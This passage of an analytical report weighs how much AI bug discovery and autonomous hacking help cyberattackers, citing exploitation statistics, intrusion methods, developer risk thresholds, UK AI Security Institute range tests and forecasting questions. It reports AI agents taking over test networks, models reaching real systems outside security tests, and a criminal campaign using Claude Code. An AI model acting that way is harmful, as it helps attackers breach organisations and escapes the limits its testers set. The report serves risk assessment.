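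### How many published flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit very few published vulnerabilities. VulnCheck (2026) found that by the end of 2025, they had exploited only about 1% of the vulnerabilities published that year. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ratio of vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited to vulnerabilities published fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In those last six months, the number published rose by 45%, but the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%, to 495.

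The gap was even wider at Microsoft, according to figures from Cisco's security researchers reported by Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Before June, Microsoft had averaged about 100 advisories a month. Its September 2026 update came with 975, and attackers had exploited three of the flaws. October's came with 1,415, and attackers had exploited one of those flaws.

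Chauvin attributes the gap to attackers' lack of time. In 2025 the US agency CISA added about 240 vulnerabilities to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit, while about 4,000 published vulnerabilities were rated "critical". If all the critical ones were usable, attackers had roughly 17 times as many flaws available as they used.

That multiple is probably too high, because CISA's list leaves out many exploited flaws. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws against its own decoy systems, and only 12 of those were on CISA's list. VulnCheck's broader list grew by 884 in 2025, which would reduce the multiple to about 4.5. That comparison is also imperfect, because more than half of the 884 had identifiers from earlier years and not all were critical. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, deliberately avoids dividing one by the other, partly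 because the number of published flaws has grown as more organisations gained the right to issue identifiers.

A more basic problem with Chauvin's argument is that "critical" doesn't mean exploitable. Attackers may ignore a flaw because they are busy, or because mitigations make it useless, and the share of flaws exploited is low in either case. In Anthropic's tests on Windows patches, Mythos Preview triggered nearly all the bugs that Microsoft had considered unlikely or less likely to be exploited. This suggests that a lack of labour explains at least some of the low share, though triggering a bug is easier than exploiting it.

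The number of attacks can also rise while the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit falls. Cisco's researchers found that published vulnerabilities had risen 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list had risen 37%. Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has had a "real but modest" impact so far, but his data end in June and may miss much of the exploitation of this summer's flaws, because half of newly exploited flaws had been public for at least 80 days when their exploitation was discovered. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published three months after Garrity's data end, found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

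### How intrusions begin

Many intrusions don't start with a software flaw. An attacker can buy a stolen password, guess a weak one or persuade an employee to hand one over. The largest collections of cases give different figures for how common each method is. Besides Verizon, Mandiant and the Sophos survey, recent figures come from Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), which covers ransomware, and Johnson's *IR trends Q3 2026* (2026), which covers cases handled by Cisco's incident responders.

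| Source | Cases | Exploited flaws | Other leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches, year to late 2025 | 31% | Phishing 16%, stolen credentials 13% |
| Mandiant | Intrusions, 2025 | 32% | Voice phishing 11%, email phishing 6% |
| Palmer (Sophos survey) | Ransomware, 2026 survey | 18% | Malicious email 26%, phishing 24%, password guessing 23% |
| Beazley Security | Ransomware, second quarter of 2026 | 14% | Stolen credentials 67% |
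| Beazley Security | Ransomware, third quarter of 2026 | 28% | Stolen credentials 47%, malware 19% |
| Johnson | All cases, third quarter of 2026 | About 33% | Phishing, slightly over a third |

Stolen credentials also accounted for 9% of Mandiant's cases, according to SecurityWeek. In all six rows, exploited flaws started at most a third of intrusions. A model that only finds bugs would not directly help attackers who used the other methods.

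The trend is less clear. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that exploited flaws became the most common way in for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report. In the Sophos survey, their share fell from 32% to 18% in a year. The sources probably disagree partly because Verizon covers all kinds of breach, while Sophos asked only about ransomware.

Even the intrusions that started with a flaw often didn't need a new one. Johnson describes long-running espionage against telecommunications companies, most of which Cisco attributes to Chinese state-backed groups. The attackers routinely got in with valid passwords and a flaw that had been public since 2023.

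Beazley Security's newest figures are the best evidence that the supply of flaws does matter to ransomware gangs. Ransomware incidents reported to the company rose by 38% between the second and third quarters. If there were 100 cases in the second quarter, there would have been 138 in the third. By the table's percentages, exploited flaws would have started 14 of the earlier cases and about 39 of the later ones, while stolen credentials would have started 67 and then about 65. Exploitation would therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the growth, which would be unexpected if gangs had already had all the flaws they could use.

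This is a rough calculation about one company's clients, and Beazley Security knew how the attackers got in for only some of the cases. It also doesn't show that the attackers found the bugs themselves. Published vulnerabilities rose by nearly 80% in the same quarter, and the company says it is tracking attackers who compare old and patched code to write exploits. It also investigated an intrusion carried out mostly by AI agents, which tried several flaws until one worked. Better tools for exploiting flaws and running intrusions could have produced the same increase even if attackers had become no better at finding bugs.

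Zero-days have some value to these gangs. VulnCheck found that the gangs began using only a small number of new vulnerabilities in 2025, but 56.4% of those came to light because someone was already exploiting them.

### Why attackers leave most targets alone

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that a shortage of skilled labour has limited the number of attacks, and that vulnerable targets have never been scarce. It calls the many organisations with neglected security "trailing-edge organisations". It cites a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Many such organisations have never suffered a serious attack, so their managers see little reason to spend more on security.

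The paper draws on several studies of attackers. One, by Ablon and Bogart, found that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. Another examined the internal operations of the ransomware group Conti, which was advertising jobs that required a lot of training. The group would presumably have attacked more organisations if it had filled those jobs.

Attackers with limited time have to be selective. Cormac Herley concluded in a 2012 study that they rationally choose targets where a successful exploit is very likely to be profitable. If a clinic is easy to break into but has good backups and no money, the days spent attacking it are wasted. A gang that finds the same bug in another hundred clinics still doesn't know which of them would pay.

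In Luca Allodi and colleagues' model of the "work-averse" attacker, developing an exploit takes a lot of work regardless of how many victims it is used against, so an attacker who already has one that works is slow to develop another. The model predicts that attackers who target many victims will mostly use one vulnerability per version of a program and prefer those that are easy to exploit. If that is right, a gang with a working exploit may have little use for a list of new bugs until its victims patch the flaw it already exploits.

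*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that AI will put trailing-edge organisations at greater risk by running more of each attack, letting less skilled people take part and making attackers harder to identify. Any of these would make it worthwhile to attack organisations that used to escape notice. Most of this uplift comes from steps other than finding bugs, though the paper also predicts that AI will find several similar bugs in the same program. An attacker could then keep spare exploits that still work after the maker fixes one of the bugs.

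Another possible explanation for the small number of attacks is that criminals hold back to avoid provoking governments. The paper argues that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as more people become able to attack, and that attackers can't always predict the damage they will cause. The alleged attackers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said afterwards that they hadn't meant to cause fuel shortages.

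### Attacks on rarely used software

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that cheap bug discovery makes rarely used software worth attacking, and this reply is also based on fixed costs.

Suppose 200 small breweries use the same stock-control program, and a gang expects to make an average of $100 from each after the cost of the intrusions, since most would pay nothing. The gang would make $20,000 in total, so it has no reason to look for a flaw that costs $30,000 to find. If AI makes discovery almost free, the gang would still lose money on a memory-corruption flaw that costs $25,000 to exploit, but it would make about $19,000 from a logic flaw that costs $1,000 to exploit. Cheap discovery therefore puts rarely used software at risk mainly where exploitation is also cheap, as it often is for web applications and neglected devices.

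The gang with 12 negotiations a month still wouldn't bother with the breweries, because it already has better victims. The attackers most likely to target them are newcomers without better options and groups that have automated the later steps of an attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* assumes an attacker of the second kind, who uses AI to find flaws, exploit them and make money from the victims, and can therefore profit even if most attempts fail. The reply is convincing under that assumption, but it then applies to AI that carries out the whole attack rather than to bug discovery alone.

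Chauvin makes a similar argument about intrusions. Many people and small organisations have had weak defences but have stayed safe because attackers were busy with more profitable victims. Chauvin thinks AI that can carry out intrusions might increase the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more.

Attackers already quickly exploit flaws in specialised software when someone supplies them. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free medical records program. More than 100 vulnerabilities in it became public in November 2026. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that the first attacks reached VulnCheck's decoy installations within a day of the first large batch's release, and that more than 1,000 followed over the next few weeks from only 12 internet addresses. None of the flaws was on CISA's list.

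The OpenEMR attacks suggest that at least some attackers had spare time but not enough flaws to exploit in this program. They don't show how many real clinics the attackers broke into, or whether AI found the flaws. Researchers had also published the flaws, so the attackers didn't need to discover any themselves.

Garrity found that content management systems, the programs people use to run websites, accounted for a third of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Most of these flaws were in WordPress plugins, which are small add-ons for websites. The number of flaws known to be exploited had already risen sharply from 2024, when security companies began recording many more plugin flaws. Some of that growth is therefore due to better records of attacks on small programs. These attacks may have been common before anyone counted them.

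### Defenders find the same bugs

Once a defender finds and fixes a bug, an attacker can no longer keep it as a zero-day. In a single release, Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check its ratings, so it is unknown how many of the bugs an attacker could have used.

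Chauvin describes the contest between attackers and defenders as moving from sparse to dense search. When discovery depended on scarce experts, each side examined a small part of the code and they rarely found the same bugs, so attackers could use almost everything they found. If AI lets defenders examine nearly all the code, few bugs will be left for attackers to exploit as zero-days.

A simple calculation shows why the transition may be difficult. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious bugs, and an attacker and a defender each find a share *p* of them independently. The attacker is left with the bugs that the defender missed:

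usable zero-days = 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If each side finds 5% of the bugs, the attacker has about 48 usable ones. If each finds 50%, the attacker has 250, and if each finds 95%, the number falls back to about 48. Better discovery on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each finds half of the bugs, and helps the defender after that. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes a similar result from Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found in 2019 that extra investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

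Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, probably found 70–80% of the severe bugs in the code it reviewed. At those rates, out of every 1,000 severe bugs, an equally capable attacker searching independently would still find 160 to 210 that the review missed. The real number is probably lower, because two searches with the same model tend to find the same bugs, and most criminals have had weaker models than Anthropic's partners have. But the estimate applies only to code that somebody reviewed, and an attacker may be the only one who ever searches the breweries' stock-control program for bugs.

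Defenders also have bottlenecks other than finding bugs. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla says finding the bugs was not enough, because its staff also had to remove duplicates, judge each bug's severity, and write and release the fixes. Smaller projects don't have that many people to call on. Anthropic's programme for securing important software had reported more than 23,000 findings, but by Garrity's count only 126 had become published vulnerabilities.

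The slowest step is getting users to install the fixes, and each fix exposes them to an n-day until they do. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the typical organisation had 50% more of them to deal with. Those figures predate the surge in patches in 2026. Chauvin expects AI bug discovery to favour defenders eventually, but expects slow patching to make 2026 and 2027 difficult.

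A bug that developers find before releasing a program doesn't create an n-day, because no customer has run the faulty code. Mozilla plans to have AI check new code as its developers add it. Cisco's researchers expect the surge in published vulnerabilities to level off once AI has worked through the old code.

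## Whether strategic attacks require breaking hardened targets

A gang that would accept any of three thousand clinics can skip the well-protected ones, but a government preparing for war often has to attack a particular target at a particular time, however well protected it is. If the government wants to stop the cranes at a rival's main naval port on the day the fighting starts, breaking into other ports won't help, and neither will breaking into the right one a month late.

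People who think AI's help matters only against hardened targets usually have attacks like this in mind. They think AI becomes a strategic threat once it can defeat strong protections at a target the attacker has chosen, and that finding bugs is a small part of doing so.

### The argument for hardened targets

The port's owners know it is a likely target, so they probably install patches promptly and employ people to watch the network. The attackers have to get in before the war, go unnoticed until it begins, and then succeed at the first attempt. Failure would hurt them more than it would hurt a gang, because it could alert the port's security team and ruin the plan.

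Staying hidden may be harder than getting in. If the port's defenders have a 5% chance of noticing the intruders each month, the chance that the intruders remain unnoticed for two years is 0.95^24, or about 29%. Cutting the monthly risk to 2% would raise that chance to about 62%. A bug-finding model would help with this only indirectly, for example because defenders are less likely to have an alert for a flaw they don't know about.

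Governments with skilled hackers could also break into neglected systems long before AI could find bugs, so a model that opens up more of those systems extends an ability they already have. But few attackers can reliably take over the port today, and a model that could do so would give that ability to many governments and perhaps some criminals.

A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, extends this reasoning. It argues that if attackers and defenders have similar bug-finding tools, the advantage shifts to work where people still add something, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment, and the use of insiders. On that view, widespread bug discovery makes the other parts of a strategic attack more important.

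### How AI developers define a dangerous model

AI developers publish thresholds for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, and several of these refer to hardened targets. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. The second route doesn't mention hardened targets, so a model that mass-produced attacks on soft ones might qualify, but a model that only found bugs would not, because the route also requires exploitation.

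The higher threshold, Critical, is much closer to the port example. OpenAI says a model reaches it by developing zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or by devising and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and Astra is the first model it has rated Critical, according to the news site OODA Loop.

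In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November it still applied the Critical threshold to both GPT-6.2 models, according to Thesis9.

Other developers have set different thresholds. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, has the clearest one for hardened targets, which is met if a model could automatically take over a company-sized network that is fully patched and protected by multi-factor authentication. A separate threshold covers finding and reliably exploiting zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them.

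Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set no formal threshold for cyberattacks. It listed the abilities the company would investigate, including finding new chains of zero-days and running large, hard-to-detect intrusions.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included soft targets, since one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. The third version, from September 2025, has a threshold for models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. That wording could cover one attack on a port or very many attacks on clinics.

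OpenAI also has a broader definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes the risk as large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems. The framework lists lowering barriers for malicious actors as one way a model could increase that risk.

These thresholds show what the companies worry about most, but they aren't evidence that models below them do little harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and points out that AI might give human attackers a massive boost before it can automate anything. For example, a skilled attacker could get a list of bugs from a model and do the rest by hand.

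"Hardened" can also mean different things. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, while Irregular found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both judgements can be right only if OpenAI counts some targets as hardened that Irregular would not call fully hardened.

### "Some victim" and "this victim"

Suppose 50,000 servers are exposed to the internet and an attacker can breach 2% of them. Those 1,000 servers are plenty for a criminal, but a spy who needs the records of one particular agency learns almost nothing from the total. The agency's chance of being breached is 2% only if its security is about average, and with a good security team it might be close to zero.

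Criminals already run campaigns on this scale. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) described a crew that had built automated scanners for 27 publicly known flaws, mostly in WordPress plugins. The crew ran the scanners against long lists of sites from a Chinese search engine for internet-connected systems. It used one flaw, in a plugin called Breeze, against more than 45,000 targets. The crew wanted many sites running a vulnerable version and had little reason to care which ones.

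Many spies fall between these two cases. An intelligence service might be satisfied with access to any of 20 foreign ministries or defence contractors. If an attack has a 2% chance of compromising each one, the chance of compromising at least one is about 33%. The value of a cheap, unreliable attack therefore depends heavily on how many different targets the attacker would accept.

### Reaching the target through its suppliers

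Even an attacker who wants one particular agency doesn't have to attack it directly. The agency probably depends on outside companies for payroll, remote support, building access and so on. Suppose it relies on 20 such systems, and each has an independent 5% chance of being breached in a year. The chance that at least one falls is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A well-defended agency could still be exposed through weaker organisations it trusts. A patient attacker could also keep trying. If the yearly risks stayed constant and independent, the chance of at least one breach over three years would be about 95%.

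The independence assumption is doubtful, because suppliers often use the same firewalls, cloud services and remote-access software. Suppose the 20 systems fall into four groups of five, and each group shares a product, so that an attacker breaches either all five or none. The chance of at least one breach is then 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. If all 20 shared the same weak product, the chance would be 5%, but a successful attack would breach all of them at once.

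The 64% figure also counts supplier breaches that give no access to the agency. The company that prints the agency's posters, for example, may have no connection to the agency's network. If one in ten supplier breaches offers a way into the agency, each supplier adds a 0.5% chance, and the total for 20 independent suppliers falls to about 10%. That is still much higher than the 2% chance that a direct attack succeeds.

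Even one time in ten may be too high. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker's agents gained control of the whole network at only about 3% of the organisations they entered, and that didn't require crossing from one organisation to another.

Some attackers have reached strategic targets through their suppliers. In December 2024 the US Treasury told Congress that Chinese state-backed hackers had reached staff workstations and unclassified documents by stealing a key from BeyondTrust, a company that provided remote technical support. BeyondTrust later concluded that the hackers had first got into one of its own cloud accounts by using a zero-day in another company's software. A bug-finding model could help a strategic attacker a great deal in cases like this, where a newly found bug in software that a supplier uses helps the attacker reach the target.

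The Russian operation against SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, shows how selective such an attacker can be. The hackers hid malicious code in an update that about 18,000 customers installed in 2020. The White House later said they went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds was not a soft supplier they happened to find, and the operation took much more than a bug. The hackers altered the company's software without its developers noticing and stayed hidden for months.

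### How state hackers have broken in

In January 2016 Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, told a security conference that state hackers don't use zero-days nearly as much as people think. He said persistence and focus will usually get them into large corporate networks by easier and less risky routes, such as malicious emails, infected websites and known flaws that nobody has patched. He described waiting for small openings, such as a weekend when a company loosens its defences so a supplier can fix something. He had the most trouble with defenders who recorded what happened on their network and read the records.

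The head of a hacking unit has reasons to play down its secret tools, and the talk is almost eleven years old. But later government reports on two Chinese operations are largely consistent with it.

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, comes closest to the imaginary attack on the port. In a February 2024 advisory, US agencies and their allies said the group was positioning itself inside American infrastructure, including energy, water and transport, so it could disrupt services in a crisis. It had kept access to some victims for at least five years. It usually got in through internet-facing devices such as routers and firewalls, using known flaws and zero-days. In one confirmed case, it probably used an unpatched, known flaw in a firewall.

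Once inside its victims' networks, Volt Typhoon mostly used stolen administrator passwords and tools already installed there, which made its activity hard to tell apart from ordinary maintenance. It also hid its connections behind a botnet of old home and office routers. Soft targets therefore helped the group stay hidden, which seems to take more skill than any other part of the job.

The hacking group that the security industry calls Salt Typhoon spied on telecommunications companies around the world. It obtained call records from American carriers, along with the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government and politics. In August 2025 the US and allied governments said the group had had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws in network devices, including one from 2018, and that investigators hadn't seen it use any zero-days.

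These two operations had strategic aims and chosen victims, but the attackers often got in through a soft target. The operations are strong evidence that a strategic attack doesn't have to begin with a hardened target, but weaker evidence that AI bug discovery would have helped, since known flaws and stolen passwords were often enough.

AI agents seem to take easy routes too. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

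In other operations, attackers did need new flaws and the skill to combine them. Stuxnet used four Windows zero-days to help it spread towards centrifuges in an Iranian nuclear plant that wasn't connected to the internet. In 2021 the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that customers of the Israeli company NSO Group were infecting up-to-date iPhones with a message the victim didn't have to open. Attackers have few other ways into an iPhone, which has no neglected server beside it and no careless administrator, so spyware makers stand to gain from better bug discovery.

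### National harm without a strategic plan

The hardened-target argument focuses on attackers who plan their effects carefully, but criminals have also caused national disruption without meaning to. In May 2021, ransomware attackers encrypted the office systems of the company that runs Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed closed for several days. The company's chief executive told the Senate that the attackers had used an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The attackers didn't need to break into the pipeline's controls or know how those controls worked.

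In July 2026 a hacker wiped Romania's entire land registry database after failing to extort money from the agency that runs it. *Hacker wipes Romania's entire land registry database* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the registry's official apps and websites had been offline for a week and the property market had come to a standstill. The extortion attempt suggests that the hacker wanted money. Breaching one organisation was enough to affect the whole country because nobody else could do its job.

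Fear of retaliation may restrain governments from such disruption more than a lack of capability does. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, said in April that fear of American retaliation would probably keep hackers from cutting off electricity, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. If so, making attacks on power companies easier would have a limited effect on how often governments carry them out. But fear of retaliation does less to restrain criminals who don't expect to cause a national crisis.

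### The AI Security Institute's test networks

Until recently, supporters of the hardened-target view could also point out that AI models had beaten only weakly defended networks in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has built several simulated networks, called ranges, for these tests. The first range that a model completed was The Last Ones, the small corporate network with a 32-step attack. The institute reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

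The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which is built around industrial equipment. In April the earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network before it reached the equipment. But both ranges were small and undefended, and the models started with access to the network.

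| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

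Zero Energy is much harder. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Active Directory systems, one each for the corporate network, its management and research. The protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on individual machines. The models started with no login details for the company's systems and had to work out for themselves how to take control of the Windows computers in the research section.

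GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 to do this, and GPT-6 Astra about 43 hours and $429. Both treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses about how its services worked, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute hadn't seen models do this in its ranges before. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer.

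The setup error, a mistake in the range's router, let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9 reports the institute's view that the models effectively started from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test therefore mainly shows that the models can take over a hardened network from a foothold, and is weaker evidence of whether they could have got in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

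The network was also less hardened than a careful company's might be. A set of Windows protections, including one that isolates login secrets, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems' latest patches dated from before September 2026, although the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Microsoft's September and October updates were exceptionally large, so a promptly patched company would have closed many holes that this network may still have had.

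Some other differences from a real company could have made the models' task harder. The network was small and lacked the cloud services, real users and forgotten old systems that can give an attacker more ways in. The models also had no internet access. The institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling" and says that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on it.

### What Zero Energy changes

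In tests, the strongest models can now beat more than soft targets. Zero Energy was a hardened target in the weaker sense, with modern protections and no planted way in, though its patches were out of date. People can no longer dismiss AI's threat to strategic targets on the grounds that models can beat only neglected networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

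But the result doesn't make bug discovery alone look more useful. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on ExploitBench's browser bugs, yet it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Although more time or different instructions might have helped, the failure suggests that taking over a hardened network requires abilities largely separate from finding and exploiting individual bugs. A model that could only find bugs would presumably have made less progress.

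Zero Energy had automatic protections but no security team, so the models could attract attention without consequences, and their ability to avoid defenders who are looking for them remains untested there. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on challenges about evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It improved more on longer attack scenarios, scoring 59% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%, and it scored 100% on short network-attack challenges. There were only 22 short challenges across three subjects, so the evasion score is a rough measure, but it suggests that models may be improving more slowly at evading detection, which Volt Typhoon did for years.

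An ordinary attacker would also have to get around these models' cyber safeguards, which the institute turned off. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around such safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For now, attackers who can steal a model or build their own are the most likely to have such abilities without restrictions.

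### Whether many small breaches can add up

If AI mostly increases the number of attacks on soft targets, those attacks might still cause strategic harm together, depending on how the victims are connected. The PaperCut campaign reached 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, an average of about eight per country. A country can usually cope with disruption to eight organisations, unless they all provide the same essential service.

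Suppose a region has 20 hospitals of equal size, and each could take 10% more patients than it has. If ransomware closes one, the other 19 have room for 1.9 hospitals' worth of patients, and the region copes. If it closes two at once, the remaining 18 have room for only 1.8, and some patients have nowhere to go. If the two closures didn't overlap, there would be no shortage. A year's worth of attacks can therefore do much more harm if automation compresses them into a week, even if the number of victims stays the same.

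NotPetya is the clearest example of many small breaches together having a strategic effect. In June 2017, Russian military hackers put destructive malware into an update for an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. The malware spread between machines using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. It disrupted much of Ukraine's economy and also hit large companies abroad, and the White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. Few of the victims were strategic targets in their own right, but the hackers hit thousands of them at once through a supplier and a known flaw.

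The attackers behind NotPetya couldn't control how far it spread, and Russian companies were among the victims. A government may accept that if it wants to punish or frighten an enemy, but if it needs one port's cranes to stop on a particular morning, it would still have to break into that port.

The harm from stolen information can build up with less notice. GreyNoise's *Open Season on Kapibala* describes an attacker, probably a Chinese speaker, who took more than 18,000 sensitive records from a western government by exploiting WordPress. The attacker's server had been scanning and attacking many kinds of technology since May 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Один сервер атаковал WordPress, Zyxel и государственные системы по всему миру*, describes an operation that moved from one technology to the next for months. The government lost the records even though the operation looks more like a broad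 search than a plan to break into a particular agency.

In a second WordPress campaign, which relied partly on AI, attackers known as CyberXero used Claude Code and got into the administration panels of 429 sites, according to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026). The more than 628,000 stolen records came from only four Ukrainian organisations. When a few victims hold most of the valuable data, a spy can reasonably search broadly to find them, and the number of breaches is a poor measure of the harm.

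*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, says that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale. Martin reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames the coming risk on flaws that organisations "tolerated for far too long". If Horne is right, the first strategic harm from AI-assisted hacking may come through soft targets, most likely where many organisations depend on the same supplier or where one neglected agency does something that nobody else can.

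## Which targets a forecasting question should name

Suppose someone had asked in January, "Will AI give attackers significant cyber uplift by the end of 2026?", and two forecasters now have to resolve the question. They agree that AI agents broke into hundreds of organisations in the PaperCut campaign, and that the best evidence about hardened networks comes from a simulation. One answers Yes because of the schools and companies the agents breached. The other answers No because nobody has shown AI breaching a well-defended power company. More evidence from 2026 wouldn't end the disagreement, because they have different target populations in mind.

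Replacing "significant" with a number doesn't help much. Successful attacks might rise 50% against small WordPress sites but not against power companies, so the overall figure would depend on how many of each the question included.

### What existing questions have asked

People resolve a forecasting question by comparing what happened with its written criteria. In most public questions about AI cyberattacks, those criteria describe the damage and hardly mention the target.

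The question *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether a major attack using large language models "in some important way" would occur before 2025. According to Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, a prediction-market copy of the question, the attack had to kill someone, cause at least $10 million in damage, or stop the basic functions of a medical facility, a government facility or a company worth at least $100 million. Shutting down either a neglected clinic or a hardened bank of that size would have counted. The forecast from 129 people stood at 0.4%, and the question resolved No.

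A nearly identical question, Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs*, had a deadline three months earlier and a forecast of 35% from 32 people, and also resolved No. An event can't be more likely to happen by September than by December, so the two forecasts were probably made on different dates or by very different crowds. For 2025, Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) was closer to a question about uplift because it required AI to play an important causal role. Only three people forecast it, at 19%.

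Other questions relied on public opinion about the cause. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The forecast was 0.5%, and it didn't happen. *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, by the same two writers, had a median forecast of 5%. Neither title specifies how well protected the victim must be.

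The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a former project of the American think tank RAND, wrote much fuller criteria. Its question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) required a state-linked attacker, substantial use of AI, and measurable disruption to critical infrastructure in one of 19 countries before 1 July 2026. It listed the sectors that counted, from electricity and ports to healthcare and food, and gave examples of sufficient disruption, such as a two-hour outage or losses above $1 million. The final forecast from its 67 forecasters was 4%, and the event didn't happen.

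Even these criteria didn't cover whether the target had patches, mitigations or security staff. A two-hour outage at an unpatched rural clinic would have counted as a Yes, just like one at a national grid operator. AI-written phishing emails could have met the AI requirement, so a Yes wouldn't have shown that the attackers needed AI. The criteria also excluded disruption caused solely by defensive measures, so a precautionary shutdown like Colonial Pipeline's might not have counted, however much fuel it delayed.

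One market, Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk*, specifies the attacker. It asks whether an AI system can meaningfully improve non-experts' ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, develop biological or nuclear weapons, or otherwise cause severe harm. Acting as a somewhat better search engine isn't enough, which gives a rough comparison with what non-experts could do without AI. But the criteria don't name a target, and a system that helped only with biology would count. Traders put the chance at 75% by January 2027, though the market has had very little trading.

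### Risk models that name the attacker and the target

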